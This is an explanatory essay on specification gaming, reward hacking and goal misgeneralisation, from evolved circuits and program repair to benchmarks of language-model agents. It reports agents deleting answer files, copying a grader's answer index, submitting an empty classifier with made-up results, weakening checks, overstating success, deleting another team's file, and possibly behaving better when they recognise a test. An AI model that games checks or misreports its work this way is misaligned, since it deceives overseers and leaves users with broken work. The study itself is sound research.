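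Designing such a circuit on paper would mean solving equations for the electrical and magnetic interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Nobody can do that, so engineers divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts may affect one another, and repeat this at higher and higher levels. Clocks, modules and strict logic levels are restrictions of this kind, and they exist largely so that people can understand the result. The genetic algorithm didn't need them because it only compared measured outputs, so any physical effect that improved a measurement could survive into the next generation. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, 1999) extends the point to electronics in general, with the hypothesis that conventional methods stay within limited regions of the possible circuits and never consider most of the rest.

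Thompson had deliberately removed the usual restrictions to see whether a search could make better use of the silicon, so the circuit's use of analogue physics was the kind of result he had hoped for. It also made the circuit dependent on one patch of one chip. An engineer would want the circuit to work on any chip of this type, but the fitness function, which served as the specification, did not measure that.

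### An oscillator that was really a radio

Paul Layzell's experiments also went wrong. He wanted an oscillator, a circuit producing a steady 25 kHz wave, made from ten transistors and no capacitors. The transistors sat on a board with a matrix of programmable switches that let a genetic algorithm connect them in any combination.

A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, and early trials that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation failed. Layzell therefore rewarded stronger output, even when it was noise, to give the search a starting point. Circuits scored higher the closer their output was to 25 kHz and the steadier its frequency. Of 20 runs, 10 produced true oscillators within 1% of the target.

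Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio waves from the PCs in the laboratory. The test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, too short a time for the radio signal to vary enough to be distinguished from an oscillation. The printed tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial and were connected to an open switch, which let almost no current through. The output voltage of these circuits rose when someone held a hand near them.

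Other circuits from the same laboratory depended on different things in the room. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current was leaking to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the computer reloaded the circuits, whether the iron was on or off, but not if it set the switches in a different order. Even in the good oscillators, swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones could shift the frequency by 30%.

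Bird and Layzell conclude that simulation makes it practically impossible to evolve a truly new kind of sensor, because the programmer has to decide beforehand which features of the environment can affect the circuit. This seems right for radio waves, since a simulated circuit cannot pick up a signal that nobody programmed. But simulated evolution may still produce results its designers didn't expect, because the simulator is software with its own faults.

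### When the flaw is in the simulator or the test

Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for the braking system that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. The programs were applying a force too large for the simulator to store, so it was recorded as zero and scored as a very gentle landing. In reality, the force would have wrecked the plane.

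Karl Sims set out to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and he scored them on their average speed over the ground. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling is fast. The problem was that average speed over a few seconds was a poor measure of walking, not that the simulated physics had a bug, such as overflow, that a programmer could fix. Sims had to let the creatures topple and settle before he started measuring.

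Charles Ofria wanted to prevent small self-copying programs, which compete for computer time, from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while, then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs that stopped copying on those inputs had survived the test and flourished outside it. Ofria changed the inputs to match the ordinary environment. This helped, but programs that used a speed-enhancing routine only some of the time could still pass by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in the main population.

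A fourth case involves GenProg, a system that uses a genetic algorithm to repair faulty computer programs. In one set of experiments, it scored each candidate program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, which left the scoring code with nothing to compare against, so it gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

Each of these programs scored highly, without any intent to cheat, for a reason the experimenter had not considered. The four cases needed different remedies. Feldt's called for correct arithmetic, Sims's for a better measure, Ofria's for observation in the real environment, and GenProg's for making the answers inaccessible to the candidate programs.

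### Patches that pass the tests

GenProg has also been checked much more systematically. It takes a program with a known fault and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It then makes random edits and scores each edited version by the number of tests passed. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software. Two related systems, RSRepair and AE, had similarly impressive results. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined what the patches did.

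| System | Defects attempted | Reported as fixed | Patch gives right output on every test input | Patch is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

The drop from 55 to 18 came from careless checking. Some tests checked only whether the program had ended with the code that signals success, and accepted the patch whatever the output was. The patches behind the drop from 18 to 2 did give the right output on every test input. Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed in this stricter sense, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as cutting a block of code or making a function return early. If a feature crashes on one test and the other tests hardly use it, a patch can pass every test by deleting the feature. Some patches also deleted security checks and opened new vulnerabilities.

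Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can do almost nothing except remove functionality. Its patches passed the tests for 27 defects and were correct for 3, results at least as good as those of the systems it imitated.

Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed each bad patch, then ran GenProg again on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced no patches, correct or incorrect. One likely reason is that GenProg's edits could rarely express a correct repair. Another is that most of the faulty programs failed just one test, so the score could improve only once that test passed and gave the search no guidance before then. Thompson's failed early score had much the same problem.

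A human programmer given the same tests would not normally delete the feature, because they know somebody wants it. A later system, Prophet, gained some of that knowledge by learning from a large collection of successful human patches, and it correctly repaired 14 of the same 105 defects.

### How often it happens

For years, researchers in digital evolution passed on by word of mouth their stories of searches that broke their designers' assumptions, and some have since published first-hand, fact-checked accounts. These accounts are good evidence that this happens, and for many different reasons. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a search will stay within its designers' assumptions. Because the cases vary, they also give people writing a test a useful list of known failures to check it against.

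A collection of anecdotes is weak evidence of how often exploitation occurs. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened, and people remember and submit the best stories, which makes exploitation look more common than it is. Undetected exploits create a bias in the other direction. Feldt investigated his results because they were suspiciously good, but an exploit that raised a score by a believable amount might have gone unnoticed and been published as an ordinary success.

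Calculating a rate requires a defined set of attempts and someone who examines every result. The study of program repair comes close to meeting these requirements. Of the 18 defects for which GenProg had a patch that actually passed the tests, 16 (about nine in ten) had no correct patch. This figure covers one system and one set of defects, and Qi and colleagues counted 36 of the 105 "defects" in that set as deliberate changes to the software rather than bugs. It would be wrong to apply the figure to evolved circuits or to present-day AI systems that write code. Still, the published literature had presented most of these patches as repairs until somebody read them one by one.

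### Testing under varied conditions

Thompson planned to make his circuit less sensitive to the chip and its operating conditions. He would take about ten FPGAs of the same type from separate batches, hold them at different temperatures, vary the supply voltage, and score each candidate on its performance across all of them. A circuit that depended on the quirks of one chip would then do badly on the others. The chips could run at the same time, so the search need not slow down. He thought success likely but not certain.

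His main evidence was that the original circuit worked across exactly the ten-degree range in which it had evolved. This is a good argument, because the temperature had varied during the search without any extra effort, and the search had produced a circuit that tolerated the variation. His other evidence, the quick recovery after the move across the chip, seems weaker. The population adapted to the new region but had to rely on a different member when it went back, so the experiment showed that the circuits could easily specialise again, not that one circuit could work perfectly in both places.

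Thompson (1998) took up the problem in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, using an apparatus called the "Evolvatron" to expose candidates to a range of controlled conditions as they evolved. The approach has worked at least for temperature, since unconstrained evolution on an FPGA has since produced a frequency discriminator that tolerates a wide range of temperatures.

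Without such measures, a circuit evolved on one modern chip can still fail on others. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a current FPGA and loaded it onto three others of the same model. It produced no output on two of them and a completely different frequency on the third. They had also built a simple oscillator by hand, and its frequency varied by only about 6% across four chips. This suggests that the chips differed little and that the evolved circuit was far more sensitive to those differences than the hand-made one, although it had not been perfectly stable on its own chip either.

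Varying the test conditions lowers the score of a circuit that depends on a particular condition, such as one temperature. But a circuit can still rely on any feature that stays the same in every test. Testing ten chips at ten temperatures would not have selected against Layzell's radios if every test took place in a laboratory full of PCs, and neither would testing ten boards all wired to oscilloscopes. Experimenters have to think of a condition before they can choose to vary it, and the conditions that caused trouble in these experiments were ones nobody had thought of. Deliberately varying everything that is easy to change, including equipment that seems irrelevant, would catch some of them.

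How the scores are combined also matters. If a circuit's score is its average over ten chips, it can fail completely on one and still score 90%. Scoring each circuit by its worst result prevents that, but early in a search nearly every candidate fails on at least one chip, so almost all score zero and there are few differences to guide the search. Robustness can also reduce performance, because a circuit that has to work on every chip can't exploit the peculiarities of one. Bird and Layzell compare evolved circuits with organisms, which tend to be efficient specialists in stable environments and generalists where conditions keep changing.

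## Specification gaming and the effect of stronger optimisation

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal specification but misses the intended outcome. An early example is Karl Sims's simulated creatures, which evolved to fall over because he scored them on speed. The definition comes from *Specification gaming* (2020), by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who had collected about 60 examples. When an AI system exploits a flaw in the reward or grader that scores it, this is usually called reward hacking.

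In one of the examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Instead of learning to pick up and place the red block, which is hard, the arm learned to flip it over. This left the bottom face on top, one block's height above the table. If the two blocks are equally tall, stacking them correctly puts the bottom face at the same height, so both outcomes earn the same reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer who had not seen the flipped block could easily omit these conditions.

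Another agent steered a boat in the video game Coast Runners, where the intended goal was to finish the race as quickly as possible. The designers also gave it a *shaping reward*, a smaller reward along the way, for hitting green blocks beside the track. The agent went round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that a full race passes 20 blocks worth 10 points each and the finish is worth 100, for a total of 300. If a small circle takes in three blocks, ten laps earn as much as the whole race, and every further lap adds 30. The agent had therefore learned the best policy available for the reward it was given.

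Designers can reward intermediate progress without this effect. They assign each position s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as the distance covered along the track. A move from s to s′ receives a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, these rewards add up over any route to the potential at its end minus the potential at its start, so a boat that returns to the same spot gains nothing from them. This fixes badly designed intermediate rewards, but it doesn't correct an error in the main goal, like the one in the Lego task.

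Designers can also avoid writing a formula by training a reward model on people's judgements, but that moves the error into the judgements or the model. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked to the human evaluator like a successful grasp. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts a recent case at OpenAI, which trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned these creatures more often, OpenAI used some of the resulting text to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins.

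### Welcome and unwelcome surprises

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game surprised human experts and proved pivotal. People admire Move 37 and laugh at the flipped block for much the same reason. In both cases, a search found something its designers had not thought of. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the difference to the specification. The rules of Go define winning completely, so every legal way of winning is intended. The Lego task permitted some behaviours that its designers would have rejected.

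They place such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad. That seems right, because the distinction depends on what the designers would accept, and designers can disagree. Someone testing whether a learning algorithm can maximise a score may count the circling boat as a success.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a borderline case of specification gaming. An AI agent running OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers and write them to a file. The honest method takes about eight steps. The agent instead listed the contents of the task folder, found an index that already contained the answers, and copied them in two steps. Thaman counts this as an exploit because the index belonged to the grader and the task description did not mention it. The case is borderline because an engineer who found and used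 such an index at work might well be praised for saving time.

### Selecting for value and error together

The height of a block's face and the number of green blocks hit are *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for the outcome people want. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

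For any candidate solution, let

score = true value + error

where the error is whatever makes the proxy differ from the intention. A search keeps candidates with high scores. A candidate can score highly because its true value is high or because its error is, and the very highest scores usually need both. So a search through more candidates selects for larger errors as well as for better solutions.

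Suppose each candidate's score is the sum of its true value and an error, which are independent and each follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 candidates then scores about 2.2 on average, and the best of 1,000 scores about 4.6. Because true value and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of a high score on average. The top scorer's true value therefore averages about 1.1 in the search of 10 and 2.3 in the search of 1,000.

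The larger search found a better solution, even though the proxy was quite poor, but its winning score overstated the result by 2.3, compared with 1.1 for the smaller search. With a noisier proxy, true value makes up a smaller share of a high score, falling to a fifth when the error has twice the standard deviation of the true value. More search still helps even then. A difference between the proxy and the intention is therefore not enough to show that stronger optimisation makes things worse.

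### Errors with heavy tails

The conclusion changes if very large errors are much more common than the normal distribution allows. A standard normal quantity exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws. Suppose instead that the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x², so that one error in 36 exceeds 6. Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed*. The true value stays standard normal. (Scores in the normal column are averages. Those in the heavy-tailed column are medians, because a few enormous errors dominate the average.)

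| Candidates searched | Score of the best, normal error | Its average true value | Score of the best, heavy-tailed error | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 38 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,200 | 0.003 |

Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error is typically about 38, while the best true value is about 3. The highest-scoring candidate is almost always the one with the largest error, and its true value is close to that of a random candidate. Here a longer search raises the score but worsens the result. An exploit such as GenProg's deletion of the files containing the correct answers acts like a very large error, because it earns a perfect score however bad the program is.

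Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often try to limit such damage by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is usually proportional to the *KL divergence*, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. This may give little protection when errors are heavy-tailed. In the example above, one answer in a trillion has an error above a million. If the new model gives such answers once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by more than 1,000 while its average true value stays the same. Its KL divergence is only about 0.001 × ln(1,000,000,000), or 0.02.

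Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2024. They also showed that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty lets the true value rise without limit. The danger therefore depends on the kind of reward. The reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warned that future rewards could be different.

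Proxy errors are often not independent of true value either. The boat can't race while it is circling, so its higher proxy score comes at the expense of the real goal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan and colleagues (2022) built four reinforcement-learning environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability, for instance by changing model size or the precision of actions. More capable agents typically earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases, the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold, because the agent switched to a qualitatively different behaviour. Tests on weaker agents would have given little warning of this drop.

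### Why an unhackable proxy is hard to find

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Such a proxy would be safe to optimise even if it were imperfect. The Lego task, with invented values, shows how hard this condition is to meet.

| What the arm does | True value | Proxy reward |
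|---|---|---|
| Leaves the red block alone | 0 | 0 |
| Flips it | 1 | 5 |
| Stacks it | 10 | 10 |

This proxy gives too high a reward for flipping but ranks the three outcomes correctly. A policy that stacks the block 40% of the time and otherwise leaves it alone has an expected true value and an expected proxy reward of 4. A policy that always flips the block has a true value of 1 and a proxy reward of 5. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true value, so the proxy is hackable.

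Leaving the flip out of the proxy, so that it earns a reward of 0, doesn't help. Moving from "always flip" to "stack 5% of the time, otherwise do nothing" then raises the expected proxy from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the expected true value from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues show that it usually isn't safe to simplify a reward by leaving out terms or overlooking fine distinctions between similar outcomes, although it seems safe at first.

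Their theorem covers all policies, including those that choose actions at random. If the proxy and the true reward rank these policies differently, the proxy can be unhackable only if one of the two is constant, meaning that it rates all policies as equally good. A constant proxy cannot help the search choose between policies. In the Lego example, the only useful unhackable proxies are the true values multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant.

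The reason is that expected reward is linear. It is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Policies with equal true reward therefore lie on parallel flat surfaces, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. If the two sets of surfaces don't coincide, they cross, and any policy with room to change in every direction can then be adjusted slightly to raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

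The condition is easier to meet when the system can choose only from a finite list of policies. The proxy in the table is unhackable if the list is "always leave", "always flip" and "always stack", because it never reverses their order. Skalse and colleagues prove that any such list has a useful unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies don't all behave alike. Training a language model is closer to the unrestricted case, because it adjusts the probabilities of different answers by small amounts.

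The theorem should worry engineers less than its wording suggests, because it only addresses whether a change that improves the proxy but worsens the true objective exists. A proxy that misvalues one outcome by a tiny amount counts as hackable, although the possible loss may be negligible. The size of the loss and whether training will reach the harmful policy have to be measured.

### Measured rates in language models

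Thaman's benchmark puts a language model in a sealed computing environment where it can run commands and write files. The four families of task are preparing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged records. Each has six steps, and the last two are scored on data the model cannot see. The instructions do not mention cheating. A task might be to train a small classifier and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the 13 models tested, read the script that checked submissions and found that it never opened the classifier. It then submitted an empty file in place of the classifier, along with plausible made-up results.

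Software rules examined the log of each run for exploits, separately from whether the answer was correct. When Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones by hand, the rules proved wrong about three of the flagged runs and none of the others. These are the results for six of the models, all of which developers released before 2026:

| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
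|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and their initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times as high. This fits the selection argument, since reinforcement learning optimises a score much more directly than imitation does. But as Thaman acknowledges, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the whole later stage of training differed. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed the same pattern, but those comparisons had more confounding factors.

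The exact percentages call for some caution. The paper reports non-zero family rates as low as 0.3%, but ten instances of six steps give only 60 observations per model and family, so a single exploit would already be 1.7%. The gap between the sibling models is much larger than this discrepancy and appeared in all four families.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses much simpler tasks, in which the model moves around a small grid drawn in text characters. Each grid has an observed reward, which the agent can see, and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. In one grid the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can also make all the tomatoes look watered by changing what it sees. GPT-5-mini obtained an average observed reward of 13.3 there but a hidden reward of only 3.4. In a grid based on the boat race, the same model kept stepping on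 and off a rewarded tile, even after noting the oscillation in its reasoning, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

These first tests are weaker evidence of gaming than the title suggests. The prompts showed each model the grid and its available actions but did not explain the goal or the rewards, so some of the poor results may be due to confusion. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that the Thinking version had achieved without being told. In the boat-race grid, all four models had a higher hidden reward than observed reward, the opposite of what gaming should produce. Confusion could also look like good behaviour. In a grid that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, one model scored well because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect.

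Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. Training widened the gap between observed and hidden reward. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, which let them settle on a locally rewarding strategy before discovering a safer one. Encouraging more exploration did not solve the problem.

The broadest public figures for current commercial models are in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted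 a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

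Small differences in this table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary and undermining the purpose of a task as cheating, so its rates aren't comparable with Thaman's. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

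How often a model cheats can also depend heavily on its circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, including many that rarely did so alone. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. A single cheating rate for a model therefore averages over the situations the testers chose.

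### Are these only faults in the tests?

A common response is that specification gaming is evidence of careless specifications and not of much about AI. On this view, somebody could have fixed the flaw in every case, for example by adding a condition to the Lego reward or moving the answer index out of reach, so the remedy is to engineer better tests and rewards.

There is good evidence for part of it. Thaman repeated the benchmark in a hardened environment, with stricter checks on submissions, protected grading files and less access to files that the task did not require. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. None of the changes was technically difficult. The original environment was a fair baseline because it followed the practice of widely used coding benchmarks, where test files are often in a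 folder that the model can read.

But the hardening dealt with exploits that Thaman already knew about, and in most of the cases here people noticed a flaw only when a system exploited it. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants known exploits in tasks so that software can reliably record when a model uses one. This makes rates easier to measure, but only for exploits that somebody has already thought of. To study other exploits, Efroni also tests whether warnings in the prompt prevent exploits that the warning doesn't describe.

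Krakovna and colleagues argue that the kind of gaming seen in simulators can also occur in the real world. A simulated robot once exploited a simulator bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. The underlying fault, they say, is a false assumption, and real tasks contain those too. For instance, the designers of a traffic management system might assume, without thinking about it, that the road network's software has no security holes. They add that a system acting in the real world can affect its own specification, because a reward is a number stored on a computer or a preference in somebody's head. A navigation service could satisfy its users by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach instead of giving good directions.

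Gaming also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites Transluce, an AI research organisation, which examined real coding sessions and found that AI assistants frequently overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints from public posts about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody verified these reports, and the 217 are 6% of complaints rather than of uses, so the collection shows only that users run into the problem.

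A language model, unlike a genetic algorithm, can be told what its designers want, but this does not always stop it from reward hacking. Rogero reproduces results from the evaluation organisation METR, which in 2025 added various requests to a task on which a model reward hacked in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the model was told "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods the designer probably intended.

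### More capable models and the rate of gaming

Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that specification would matter more as algorithms improved, because a very good algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. The experiments by Pan and colleagues fit this argument. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers tried many ways of training models by reinforcement learning on tasks with exploitable checks. The models learned to exploit the checks very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. This also fits the argument, because a flaw does not harm training if the search never finds it.

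Recent models can also search for flaws while they work. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, older systems found exploits through random trial, while newer ones often reason about how people will evaluate them and then plan an exploit in several steps. In Thaman's benchmark, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually as a sensible way to save time.

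It is much less clear whether more capable models game more *often*. Rogero summarises four conflicting sources. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally did, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On a benchmark of impossible coding tasks, more capable models also generally gamed more, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On a benchmark of long coding projects, more capable models gamed less. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in June 2026, cheated more on METR's software tasks than any other public model METR had tested on the same system.

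Gray Swan's figures count against a simple rule that more capable models cheat more often. Two recent OpenAI models had the lowest rates, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as its predecessor, Opus 5. In Thaman's older group of models, Claude Opus 4.5 completed slightly more tasks than o3 and had no recorded exploits on the standard versions, compared with 11.8% for o3.

These results are compatible with the selection argument, which describes what happens when a search optimises a *fixed* proxy harder. Developers change the proxy by repairing exploitable training tasks, penalising cheating they detect and training models on examples of honest work. A newer model is therefore usually more capable and trained to optimise a different score, so comparing released models mixes the two effects. Pan and colleagues held each reward constant while varying capability, so their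 experiments are better evidence about capability itself, though they used much simpler agents.

A low exploit rate on one set of tasks may not carry over to harder ones. Thaman made the honest solution to each task more laborious by adding data, tightening limits and adding checks, but left the available exploits unchanged. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The two Claude 4.5 models rose from 0% to 1.2% and 1.8%, which is too little to be convincing individually, but a rise in every model is unlikely to be chance. People tend to give more capable models harder work, so a model whose rate has fallen on a fixed set of tasks could still game tasks just as often in use. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that carries out 1,000 similar tasks a day would cheat on about eight of them.

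GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, the lowest on the tracker, may also have an explanation other than honesty. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. If it behaved better because it recognised some of Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, its rate in ordinary work would be higher.

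## When the objective is right and the system learns something else

Fixing a faulty reward removes a loophole but does not determine what the system will learn. Many different systems can satisfy a correct specification equally well, with the same high test score. This is called *underspecification*. Training produces only one of these systems, and people often discover which one they have only when conditions change.

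D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how much systems can differ when only their random starting weights change. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 on the same photographs, then tested each copy on new ordinary photographs, digitally degraded ones, and photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

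| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies perform almost identically on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, a copy two standard deviations above the average would score about 24%, and one two standard deviations below would score about 15%. Pixelation lowers the average because it makes the task harder for every copy, but this doesn't explain the spread. The scores vary because training on ordinary photographs does almost nothing to favour a network that copes with pixelation over one that doesn't. Choosing the copy with the best score on ordinary photographs would not have helped much, because that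 score correlated only weakly with accuracy on degraded images.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies, again differing only in random starting values, and the copies' accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. In two of the copies, the predicted risks matched the actual rates of disease almost equally well on the four familiar camera types but not on the fifth, so the quality of the predictions at a clinic using that camera would depend on which copy it happened to get.

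### Two goals with identical rewards

Training can leave the goal of a system that acts underspecified. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when the system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin.

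The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else scores. In the training levels it always sits at the right-hand end, and touching it ends the level. Compare this reward with an imaginary one that pays 10 points for reaching the right-hand end:

| What happens | Reward for the coin | Reward for the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| Training level: the agent reaches the end and the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Training level: the agent dies on the way | 0 | 0 |
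| New level: the agent runs past the coin to the end | 0 | 10 |
| New level: the agent takes a coin halfway along | 10 | 0 |

In the training levels, the two rewards always have the same size and arrive at the same moment. Their totals are therefore equal, with or without discounting, and the learning algorithm would make the same adjustments for either. More training on these levels could not favour the coin. Which goal the network learns depends on other things, such as which one is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn the unintended goal when that goal uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback.

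When researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The raw success rate can hide this, because an agent often bumps into the coin on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

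Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the learned goal. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits half of the randomly placed ones by accident, it misses 10 points in 1% of levels, an average loss of 0.1 points per level. Even this tiny difference can affect what the agent learns. But a difference in reward isn't always enough to correct the learned goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger area around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

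They define "pursuing a goal" by comparing two probabilities for the path τ that the agent takes. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability that a policy aiming at some reward would produce the path, averaged over possible rewards. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability that a policy with no aim would produce it, averaged over such policies. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the agent must still be able to achieve the intended goal. Their definition depends only on whether the agent's behaviour accomplishes a goal, so the agent need not desire that goal or represent it internally.

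### Would the objective have scored the behaviour highly?

Goal misgeneralisation and specification gaming can look alike from outside, since in both cases a capable system does something its designers didn't want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists both among the synonyms and near-synonyms of reward hacking. Shah and colleagues separate them by cause, attributing specification gaming to incorrect feedback and goal misgeneralisation to feedback that is correct but fits more than one goal.

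This suggests that we can tell specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation by scoring the bad behaviour with the training objective. The boat that circled to hit the same green blocks scored very well, so it was gaming its specification. If the score is low but the system still acts competently, the problem is goal misgeneralisation.

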